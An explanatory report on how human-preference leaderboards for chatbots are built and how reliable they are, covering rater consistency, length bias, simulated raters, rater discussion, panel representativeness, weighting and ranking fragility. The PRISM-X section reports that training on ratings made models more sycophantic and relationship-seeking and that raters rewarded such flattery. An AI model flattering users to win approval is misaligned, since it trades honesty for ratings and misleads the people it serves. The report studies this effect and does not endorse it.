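People ranked and scored the models in the same round, with the same conversations in front of them, so this is not a retest. Even so, their favourite differed between the ranking and the scores in nearly a third of rounds. SciArena's researchers were more consistent even weeks later, but they compared only two answers. Ranking four similar models is harder, and a small slip on a slider can change which one comes first.

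The final rankings showed no statistically significant difference between the personal and pooled models, but the more detailed scores showed the personal model ahead by 1.5 points out of 100. Participants also said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personal model than for the standard one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, although no money changed hands. A finer scale can therefore detect a difference with fewer raters, but a 1.5-point gap may be too small for anyone to care about.

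Training on the pooled ratings of a very varied group produced most of the benefit, and fitting a model to each person added little. This also matters for demographic leaderboards, because it suggests that people share many of their preferences. But Kirk and colleagues point out that participants may have returned to the subjects they discussed in 2023. If so, the pooled model had already learned what each of them liked on those subjects.

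Behaviour was a much weaker guide to preference. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. The top model on these measures was the one people said they preferred in only about 30–39% of cases, while picking at random among four models would match 25% of the time. People may write more to a chatbot because they enjoy it or because it has misunderstood them and they need to explain again, and a ranking based on usage alone would not distinguish between these reasons.

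### Longer conversations still reward length and flattery

Participants were more likely to choose longer opening answers, with each additional 100 characters associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. Over the whole conversation, each additional 100 characters was associated with 15% higher odds of ranking first. The second figure looks smaller only because a conversation contains much more text. The models with extra training wrote 71 more characters than the others in their opening answers and 297 more over the conversation. Differences of that size correspond to 38% higher odds of having the opening answer chosen and 51% higher odds of ranking first.

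The effect in the opening answer is easier to interpret, because later in a conversation people may talk more to a model they already like, which lengthens its side. Length also explains much of the pooled model's lead and most of the prompted model's poor result, since the prompted model wrote the shortest answers. The personal model kept a significant lead over the standard one after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

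On HUMAINE, by contrast, longer answers had no advantage. The number of turns doesn't seem to explain the difference, because length still correlated with success in PRISM-X after a full conversation. The typical length of the answers might explain it. PRISM-X's opening answers averaged about 260 to 355 characters, or 45 to 60 words, so another 100 characters could add a useful suggestion. Most of HUMAINE's models probably write far more than that by default, so extra text is more likely to be padding.

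Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned praise) and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for instance by claiming to share the user's experiences). Training on people's ratings increased both and made answers more specific to the user's situation.

Participants rewarded all three traits, even after an adjustment for length. A one-point increase in specificity was associated with a score 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Training had raised sycophancy by half a point, so that increase accounts for only about one point of the trained models' advantage. HUMAINE's raters also rewarded flattery slightly.

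PRISM-X gives some reason to doubt that longer conversations expose flattery by making the praise repetitive. When a chatbot became more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to be slightly more agreeable and approving, and the chatbot then flattered a little more in return. These effects were small, and the study does not show that people enjoyed flattery more at the end of a conversation than at the start. Ratings given after a few minutes also can't show whether a flattering chatbot leaves someone worse off after several months.

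### Simulated raters

Longer sessions take more of the raters' time, which is one reason to consider replacing raters with an AI model. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant, giving it the person's demographic details, values and description of good AI behaviour. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

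| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Same top model |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own scores | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

The simulated raters reproduced the overall result well, with model strengths estimated from their rankings correlating at 0.98 or 0.99 with those from the human rankings. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, but the version that held its own conversations also matched the full human order. The version that read the real conversations swapped the personal and pooled models, which people had barely separated either.

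Poor individual predictions can still produce the right average, because a slight tendency to favour the right models becomes clear over the 1,855 rounds compared. GPT-4o also rewarded length, specificity and sycophancy about as much as people did. But a leaderboard meant to show how older people or Brazilians differ from everyone else needs more than the right overall average.

The order of presentation affected the simulated raters far more than the human ones. People ranked the model in the last position best in 28.6% of rounds, slightly above the expected 25%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best only 7% of the time. Shuffling the models, as Kirk and colleagues did, stops this bias from favouring any one of them, but the bias still adds a lot of noise.

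The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. GPT-4o often chose general policy topics such as remote work or a universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Its messages were more polished and much more flattering than people's. The models under test gave GPT-4o more opinionated and more specific answers than they gave people, so a simulated rater can change the answers it is supposed to judge.

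These results apply to one fairly simple method with a model from 2024. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators are trained specifically to imitate people, and these may do better. Anyone who wants to use them for a leaderboard would need to repeat the comparison with real raters, including the check on individual verdicts.

### What happens when raters discuss their answers?

None of the public leaderboards described so far has its raters discuss the answers before they vote. SocialArena's raters write a justification for each preference, but doing so doesn't expose them to other raters' reasons. There seems to be no controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 of discussion between people who judge chatbot answers. The best experimental evidence is older and comes from crowdsourcing, in which online workers do small tasks for pay.

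In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were complicated. For instance, holding national office in a country counted as evidence of living there, but working in a city did not. Some workers had to explain their answers. Anyone who disagreed with an earlier worker could read that worker's explanation and reconsider.

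This raised individual workers' accuracy from 58% to 78% when the system selected people who wrote more complex explanations. On the same budget, the full method answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote.

The majority vote's result shows why extra votes are sometimes a poor substitute for discussion. If each worker independently had a 58% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 11 would be right about 71% of the time. But on hard questions many workers make the same mistake, and more votes only reinforce it. Discussion gives the one person who has noticed the relevant rule a chance to tell the others.

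Discussion gives people who are wrong the same chance to persuade others as people who are right. In an early version of MicroTalk, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments persuaded to correct a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues also tried showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered, but this didn't make them more accurate.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the written explanation with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. They used similar questions about where people had lived, and compared the chat with their own version of MicroTalk. Live discussion improved workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading a single counterargument. The groups were small, with 38 worker places across three batches of discussion and 12 workers in the comparison group.

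Discussion had an even larger effect on a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers. The accuracy of twelve workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. This test had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the questions. The researchers had checked in advance that every puzzle had one best answer, and they paid workers extra for finishing with that answer.

The transcripts suggest why people changed their answers. In the task about where people had lived, 79% of the changes came after a convincing argument and 18% after a worker learned something about the rules. In the word puzzle, 28% came after the two workers agreed on what a concept in the question meant. Chatbot raters could have a similar misunderstanding if one takes "better" to mean more accurate and another more pleasant. Clearer instructions would be a cheaper remedy than discussion.

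Live discussion took workers 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering. Workers spent much of the extra time waiting for the other person to reply. Chen and colleagues recommend live discussion for difficult test sets and important decisions, and advise against it for ordinary data labelling. An extra four minutes would greatly lengthen a quick arena vote, but would add little to the work of GDPval's graders, who already spend more than an hour on each comparison.

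### Conformity and real disagreement

All these accuracy gains come from questions with a correct answer, but many votes on chatbots partly reflect taste or values. The main objection to discussion is that raters may give in to the group, so the result looks like a consensus when they still want different things.

Even polite conformity among raters could change leaderboard scores a good deal, without changing anyone's taste or teaching them anything about the models. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer model A because it gives blunt advice, and 40% prefer B because it is gentler. If they vote separately, A leads by 70 points on the Elo scale. Now suppose that raters meet in random groups of three and everyone votes with their group's majority. A then gets 65% of the votes, and its lead grows to 106 points. In groups of nine, A would get 73% of the votes and lead by 175 points.

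The results would also look more certain than they were. If each group of three always ends in agreement, its three votes carry only as much information as one, so treating them as independent would make the uncertainty range too narrow by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three).

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) designed a procedure that lets people keep disagreeing. The researchers used the question about where someone had lived, which has a correct answer, and a more subjective one about whether a text was sarcastic. Workers first answered alone. The system then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter, and each group discussed the case in two rounds of text chat under invented names.

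Afterwards each worker gave a final answer, which the others couldn't see until everyone had decided. Workers could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label. Those who had agreed with everyone from the start got other tasks to fill the time, so workers couldn't avoid work by agreeing.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion could improve accuracy, which supports the earlier experiments. Whether a group settled its disagreement depended on the reasons for it, how divided the members were at the start, the amount and quality of the discussion, and the type of task. They argue that disagreement is informative and that a discussion need not end in consensus. This is a strong reply to the objection, because the damage in the example above comes from forcing or rewarding agreement. They also cite jury research in which requiring unanimity made people change their verdicts more often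 and feel more confident in the result, so confidence after a discussion is poor evidence that the group got it right.

The safeguards can't remove all the pressure. The chat included a summary of the group's votes, so a dissenter could see that the other two disagreed. Some people will doubt themselves in that position even if their final answer is private. An experiment could measure this by showing some raters only the group's votes and others only the group's arguments. If the votes alone changed as many minds as the arguments did, conformity would be the likelier explanation.

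A leaderboard could publish each rater's votes from before and after the discussion. The first set would preserve the original spread of preferences, and comparing the two would show which ones changed. The leaderboard could also limit what raters share. If one rater discovers that a chatbot has cited a medical trial that doesn't exist, the others should know before they vote. But they don't need to agree on whether the chatbot's advice was too blunt, so each can judge that alone.

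## How well do recruited panels represent the public?

Longer conversations, finer ratings and discussion change how raters judge, but the results still depend on who the raters are. HUMAINE and PRISM recruit from online panels, so the claim that they are more representative than Arena holds only if those panels resemble the population the results are supposed to describe. Leaderboards often don't define that population clearly.

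### Representative of whom?

A ranking could be meant for all adults, people who already use chatbots, one profession, or people affected by chatbots, whether or not they use them. A company choosing a model for its existing subscribers can ignore people who would never subscribe. A government agency that wants to put a chatbot on its benefits website has to consider even people who would rather not use one, because some claimants will have no other convenient way to get an answer.

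A sample can suit one of these purposes but not another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which Meta tried to recruit raters who matched each country's users of generative AI. In its balanced American subset, 18% of raters were 55 or over, which was within five percentage points of the target. That share is about right for a study of AI users but less than half of what a study of American adults would need, since 38% of them are that old.

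*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from a group of panels led by the polling company Ipsos, both surveyed in late 2024. In the Prolific sample, 64% of people had had a conversation with an AI or a robot, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample's greater experience with AI is probably an advantage in a ranking for chatbot users and a bias in a ranking for all adults.

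Current users are the easier group to target, because they know what they want from a chatbot and are easy to find online. But this group changes quickly, as PRISM's returning participants showed, so rankings based on users in 2023 and 2025 reflect the preferences of different people. The group also excludes anyone who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped. If older people give up more often because the models suit them poorly, a sample that matches current users will contain fewer of them, and the ranking will understate how poorly the models suit them.

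National quotas are almost useless for recruiting members of a single profession, since a sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about four doctors. A medical leaderboard has to recruit doctors separately and balance them by specialty and experience instead of by age and political party. People affected by others' use of chatbots are even harder to reach. A job applicant whose CV a chatbot has summarised for an employer never sees two summaries to choose between, and no leaderboard covered so far recruits such people.

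### What weighting costs

Prolific defines a representative sample as one whose demographics closely match those of a target population. Researchers can match them with quotas during recruitment or with weights afterwards. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample.

In SEAL Showdown, 7.4% of users were 55 or over, compared with roughly 37% of American adults. Weighting the raters to match that share would give each older rater a weight of 37 / 7.4, or 5.0, and each of the others a weight of 63 / 92.6, or 0.68.

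The weighted result has the right age mix but is less precise, because 74 people in every 1,000 now determine 37% of it. Any luck in their answers counts five times. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 raters, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,279. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,279 = 439, or about 44% of the original. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points.

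The loss of precision from weighting depends on which population the sample is meant to represent. If Showdown aimed to represent AI users and 18% of them were 55 or over, the weights would be 2.4 for that group and 0.89 for younger raters, and 1,000 raters would have an effective sample size of 859. An analyst therefore needs to know the target population before deciding that a sample is too skewed to use.

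Weighting can make a leaderboard with few raters less accurate. Suppose older raters choose model A ten percentage points less often than younger ones. Without weights, Showdown's age mix would put A's win rate three points too high, and correcting that is well worth the lost precision. If the groups differ by only two points, the unweighted win rate is off by 0.6 points, and weighting a small sample would add more error than it removes. Weighting breaks even when the age groups differ by about six points with 1,000 raters, or about two points with 10,000.

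Recruiting the right mix of people from the start avoids most of this loss. Because Prolific had filled quotas for the sample of 1,510, weighting it to the census only reduced its effective size to 1,269. But the quotas did not cover education. Only 0.7% of that sample, or about 11 people, had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. To make those 11 people represent a tenth of the country, researchers would have to count each of them about 15 times.

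### People who join panels and people who don't

Quotas and weights correct the size of each group but leave the panel's self-selection in place. If *p* is the share of a group that belongs to the panel, the error that remains after perfect weighting is

error = (1 − p) × (members' average − non-members' average)

Suppose people over 55 who take paid online studies choose model A 60% of the time, while other people over 55 choose it 50% of the time. A panel drawn from the first group will put the figure for everyone over 55 at about 60%, whether it has 100 members that age or 10,000.

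The share *p* is tiny in practice. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives Prolific's active pool as 101,954 people in the US and 53,504 in the UK, which is roughly one American adult in 2,600 and one British adult in 1,000. Almost the whole difference between members and non-members therefore ends up in the result.

The people who answer a given study are only part of the pool and may not be typical of it. In the same paper's survey, workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in the US, the UK and Canada. Experienced participants may judge chatbots differently from novices, for example because they have already used several in earlier studies. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a German-language survey on Prolific that was open to eligible members until 1,200 places were full. The respondents were expected to be younger,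 more left-leaning and more educated than the population.

### How large are the errors?

Researchers can measure this problem when another source gives the true answer. The most detailed recent comparison is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, published in 2023. In the summer of 2021, Pew put the same questions to six samples, each of about 5,000 American adults. Three came from opt-in sources and three from panels that invite people by post at randomly drawn addresses. Pew weighted all six the same way and checked them against government surveys and records on subjects such as health, work and voting.

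| Average error, in percentage points | Opt-in samples | Probability-based panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 benchmarks | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Adults aged 18–29, 25 benchmarks | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 10.8 | 3.6 |

The opt-in samples had quotas for age by gender, ethnicity and education, and the weighting covered 12 variables, including volunteering, religion and how often people went online. No chatbot leaderboard makes as many adjustments. Even so, Pew Research Center found errors above five points on 51% of the benchmarks for the opt-in samples, compared with 11% for the probability-based panels.

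The errors for young and Hispanic adults are the most worrying for demographic leaderboards, because these publish a separate ranking for each group. Pew Research Center attributes much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults, 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. On the probability-based panels, the figure was 1–2% in each group. Some of these people had probably also given a false age or ethnicity. Pew has warned that statistical adjustments assume this information is accurate. Weighting makes the error worse if it increases the influence of someone who isn't in the group.

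Bogus respondents should do less damage to a pairwise comparison than to a poll. Always answering yes in a poll pushes every estimate in the same direction, but always choosing the left-hand answer favours neither model if the site shuffles their positions. If 15% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 64% shrinks to about 62%, much as it would with careless voters on Arena. HUMAINE's minimum conversation length and automatic checks should also discourage rushing. Pew did not name its suppliers, so its figures are a reason for caution about opt-in sampling in general, not a measurement of Prolific.

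Probability-based panels have their own weaknesses. All three overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, because people who vote are also more willing to answer surveys. Two of the opt-in samples were within one point. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) describes these panels' response rates as very low. Random invitations prevent people from signing themselves up, but some people still ignore the first letter, decline to join, or drop out later.

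The comparison between Prolific and Ipsos is newer and concerns AI directly. After weighting, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. For instance, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The researchers then tested whether differences in traits such as age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained the gaps between the samples on six broader measures. These differences explained 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 8% of the gap in caution about sentient AI. On the other four measures, adjusting for them would have widened the gap.

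That result suggests that a leaderboard can't correct a Prolific sample simply by including AI use in its weighting. It is less clear which sample was closer to the truth, because the Ipsos participants also came from commercial panels and there is no official record of how Americans feel about sentient AI. The public's true win rate for one chatbot over another is also unknown, so the nearest thing to a benchmark would be a set of comparisons judged by both an opt-in sample and a probability-based sample. No leaderboard appears to have published such a set.

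### How much do demographic traits explain?

Matching a sample on age, ethnicity and politics helps most if those traits are closely related to what people prefer. Statisticians measure the strength of that relationship as the share of variance explained, which is 0% if the traits don't help predict a person's answer and 100% if they determine it.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed ten sets of ratings in which people had judged whether texts were toxic, polite, ironic or socially acceptable. The raters' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, and the highest figure included their attitudes and habits as well as their demographics. The texts usually explained far more. By contrast, a similar set of traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

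Demographic groups can differ clearly in their ratings even when demographics explain only a small share of the variance. For one of the ten datasets, described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate how offensive online comments were. On a five-point scale, Black raters' scores were about 0.6 points higher than Hispanic raters' scores for the same comments. Yet all the demographic traits together explained only 2.9% of the variance, because people within each group disagreed so much with one another.

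Votes on chatbots can follow the same pattern, as Prolific has pointed out about HUMAINE. Suppose that two groups of equal size compare models A and B, and A wins 55% of the votes in one group and 45% in the other. Group membership then explains just 1% of the variance in votes:

0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01

Someone who knew a voter's group could predict a single vote correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%. But chatbot A leads by 35 Elo points in the first group and trails by 35 in the second, so separate rankings for the two groups would still be worth publishing.

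How much raters' traits explain their ratings depends on the question and on which traits are measured. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news posts, the content of the posts explained 13.1% of the variance in how stirred up people felt, and adding a broad set of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6%. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), the best single predictor of how someone rated toxic comments was whether they considered such comments a problem, followed by race. Leaderboard operators who want to explain why raters disagree might learn more from asking them what they use chatbots for than from adding another demographic question.

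Even people's stated priorities may add little to predictions of which answers they will prefer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict which answers PRISM's participants preferred from their stated priorities and their behaviour in other conversations. This personal information improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants liked in general improved them by 1.11 points. A typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well, so people may have stable preferences that PRISM can't measure.

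Panel participants want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the 1,500 descriptions of good AI behaviour that PRISM's participants wrote in 2023. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of participants. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, including cited sources, expert opinion and a willingness to state unpopular views. Some people wanted a chatbot to behave like a human, and others objected to that. Deciding which value a sentence expresses is subjective, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

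If demographic traits explain 3% of the variation in preferences, a panel with the wrong age mix may represent the public nearly as well as one with the right mix. But the right mix is then also weak evidence that a panel is representative, because people who join panels could still differ from people who don't in the factors behind the other 97%.

Simulated raters are a poor substitute for missing groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate the influence of demographics. In a long-running American survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. A leaderboard with simulated Republicans and Democrats would probably show a much deeper political divide over chatbots than exists.

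### Community Alignment, a larger and more varied panel

Meta tried to widen the pool of raters with a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English, versus 1% in PRISM. The median rater held 26 conversations. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same answers, which they can't do when everyone writes their own prompt.

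Raters chose the best of four answers. Zhang and colleagues found that independently generated answers tend to express similar values, even when they come from different models. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, all four answers may offer secular comfort. A religious rater then cannot show a preference for an answer that mentions faith. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked one model, Llama 3.3, to write several answers at once and make them reflect diverse values. On a set of everyday prompts, this raised the chance that at least one of four answers expressed traditional values, such as religion and family ties, from 15% to 60%.

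Better recruitment can improve a leaderboard only so much, because raters have to choose among the answers the models ordinarily give. If every model replies to grief in the same secular way, religious raters will choose on length or tone, and a perfectly representative panel may produce the same ranking as an unrepresentative one. A "both bad" button would record some of the raters' dissatisfaction, but not the reason for it.

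Zhang and colleagues support their argument with a separate survey of 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited participants to match national populations. Participants chose between answers the researchers had selected to express opposing values. The researchers report that preferences varied widely within every country, and that the English answers of 21 leading models matched the values of only 41% of people.

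The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The fourth option for each prompt was Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The main analysis excludes those choices because the ordinary answer usually duplicated one side of the value scale. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two value scales, so with 61% of choices removed, an American's position on each scale would rest on roughly three choices. People who picked at random would also be scattered across the scales, so some of the reported variety must be noise. Comparing which way each person leans on two separate halves of their prompts would show how much.

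Recruiting raters for the dataset was difficult even with Meta's resources. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. After a first round in spring 2025, Meta ran a second that autumn to find more people from the groups it had missed. Zhang and colleagues then selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, totalling 2,215 people.

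Selecting a subset is simpler for later users than weighting, but it wastes data. The American subset keeps 350 of 672 raters. Weighting all 672 to the same mix would have given an effective sample of about 600, assuming the three traits are roughly independent.

Neither method made the raters representative by education. In the balanced American subset, 41% of raters had at least some postgraduate education, and only 9% had not gone beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues call the dataset the most representative of its kind but warn against treating the balanced subsets as fully representative samples.

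### Which languages and countries are missing?

Most of these panels effectively require participants to know English. PRISM recruited English-speaking workers, and HUMAINE covers only the US and the UK. Community Alignment included conversations in Portuguese, but it gave its instructions in English and asked for written explanations in English so that its managers could check them. A Brazilian who speaks only Portuguese therefore could not take part. In countries where people learn English mostly through long schooling, this requirement also excludes people with less education. None of Community Alignment's five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Arab world.

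People in places missing from a panel may mean different things by the same words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a series of public dialogues in which participants from several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. Survey answers on whether accessibility mattered would have shown only the agreement.

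Recruiting English speakers from more countries would not be enough, because a model's behaviour can change with the language. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, nearly all the models expressed secular and individualist values in English, while some shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. When asked to introduce an essay on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. Two Indians with the same tastes would therefore be judging different answers if one voted in English and the other in Hindi.

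The survey of 15,000 people gives some reason to think that leaving out languages matters more than leaving out countries, at least for everyday requests. Preferences were distributed similarly in all five countries. However, questions about religion or politics might have shown larger differences between countries, and the small number of choices per person could have hidden some differences. Leaderboards could test the effect of language by asking bilingual raters to compare the same models in both languages. If the same people preferred GPT in English and Gemini in Hindi, the difference could not be due to who joined the panel.

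## How reliable are the rankings, and do they agree with one another?

A ranking can be unreliable even if the panel perfectly mirrors the public. The order might change if the same people judged again, if other people judged the same answers, or if the leaderboard drew a new sample of raters. A ranking that stays the same in all three cases may still differ from another leaderboard's.

### Asking the same person again

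Few projects have people repeat a judgement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots that remember them, did so on a small scale. Raters recruited through Prolific compared two answers to a query they had once sent to ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had notes about the rater for only one of them. Three days later, ten raters judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of cases.

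In some of the other 32% of cases, raters may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversed their preference. Still, 68% is low given that the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Raters who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better", but with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance.

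If raters repeat 68% of their votes, a leaderboard could understate a model's lead. Suppose each rater has a fixed preference and votes for it with probability *r*. Two votes by the same rater match with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.68 when *r* is 0.8. If 60% of raters prefer model A, it will get 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56% of the votes. Its lead over an even split falls from ten points to six, and the leaderboard needs nearly three times as many votes to detect it. With SciArena's researchers, who repeated 94% of their verdicts, the lead would shrink by less than a point.

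Experts who judged identical work agreed with each other in 71% of cases on GDPval and 82% on SciArena. Such agreement is hard to measure on Arena, HUMAINE and Showdown, because users write their own prompts and rarely judge the same answers as anyone else.

These rankings can be reliable even if raters often disagree. If chatbot A wins 55% of all votes against chatbot B, two voters picked at random will agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), but with enough votes A's lead will still be clear.

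### How many votes separate two models?

With *n* independent votes, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 0.98 / √n. The margin equals a model's lead over 50% when *n* = 0.96 / lead². For a 55% win rate, that is 0.96 / 0.05², or 384 votes.

| True win rate | Gap in Elo points | Votes needed for the margin to equal the lead | Votes needed to detect the lead four times out of five |
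|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 96 | about 200 |
| 55% | 35 | 384 | about 780 |
| 52% | 14 | about 2,400 | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | about 9,600 | about 19,600 |

The last column is the safer guide. If A's true win rate is 52%, about half of all samples will show a lower rate by chance, so a site that collects only 2,400 votes will miss A's lead about half the time.

Differences between groups of raters take more votes to establish. If chatbot A wins 55% of votes from older people and 50% from younger people, it takes about 770 votes from each group to bring the margin of error down to the size of that five-point difference.

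HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, so its 23,978 comparisons average about 63 per pair. With 63 votes, the margin of error is 12 percentage points. Prolific gave more comparisons to closely matched models, but 63 is far too few to separate models with neighbouring ranks using only their head-to-head votes.

Sites with more votes often have more models too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a public release of about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025. The votes cover 53 models, or about 99 votes per pair of models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an open arena run by the French government. That is only 21 votes per pair.

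### Using evidence from other pairs

The rankings are more precise than you would expect from these counts, because the Bradley-Terry model compares models A and B using their results against a third model, C, as well as their results against each other. Statisticians call this *borrowing strength*.

Two models, A and B, can be compared indirectly through their results against a third model, C. Both sets of results contain error, so an indirect comparison is worth half as much as a direct one based on the same number of votes. On HUMAINE, any two models share 26 possible opponents, and those 26 indirect comparisons are together worth 13 direct ones. Adding the direct comparison makes 14, so the 63 direct votes on a pair become the equivalent of 14 × 63, or about 890.

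This calculation assumes that all pairs of models are compared equally often and that the models are roughly equal in strength. Under those assumptions, a shortcut is to divide the total number of comparisons by one less than the number of models.

| Source of votes | Models | Comparisons | Direct votes per pair | Equivalent votes per pair | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
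| Showdown, March 2026 | 26 | 167,000–334,000 | 510–1,030 | 6,700–13,400 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Arena's 2025 release | 53 | about 136,000 | 99 | 2,600 | 1.9 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | 116 | 137,113 | 21 | 1,200 | 2.8 |
| HUMAINE, ICLR paper | 28 | 23,978 | 63 | 890 | 3.3 |
| MedArena | 12 | 1,571 | 24 | 140 | 8.2 |
| One demographic group on HUMAINE | 28 | 1,848–2,636 | 5–7 | 70–100 | 10–12 |

HUMAINE's overall ranking can separate two models if one would win 55% of votes against the other, but not if it would win 52%. Within a single demographic group, even a 58% win rate is hard to distinguish from 50%.

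Data on combinations of traits are even sparser. Petrova and colleagues had only 26 comparisons from Black supporters of Reform UK, so this group did not compare at least 352 of the 378 pairs of models. Partial pooling can't fill that gap, because the ranking it produces for a group with few votes mostly reflects the overall ranking.

Borrowing strength also assumes that one score per model is enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines how that assumption fails in Arena's votes and cites another study that found it violated overall. As a result, the scores can exaggerate or understate the gap between two particular models. The paper also reports that allowing for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, barely improved predictions of new votes. Indirect evidence therefore seems a better guide to which model is ahead than to how far ahead it is.

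### Two votes that changed the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for small sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Testing every possible set would take too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to check that the order had changed. This method can prove that a ranking is fragile but not that it is robust, because it may miss a combination of votes that would change the order.

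Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to lift one version of GPT-4 past another. In both votes, the version that rose had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. One voter had asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Two votes were enough because an upset moves a model's score more than an expected result does.

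Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about which version ranked first before the two contests were removed. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so the version that lost both contests must have been second.

Senior researcher Tamara Broderick suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the two voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's in both cases.

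They ran the same test on data from other arenas, from two sports, and from MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. For MT-bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the answers.

| Data | Judges | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
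| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
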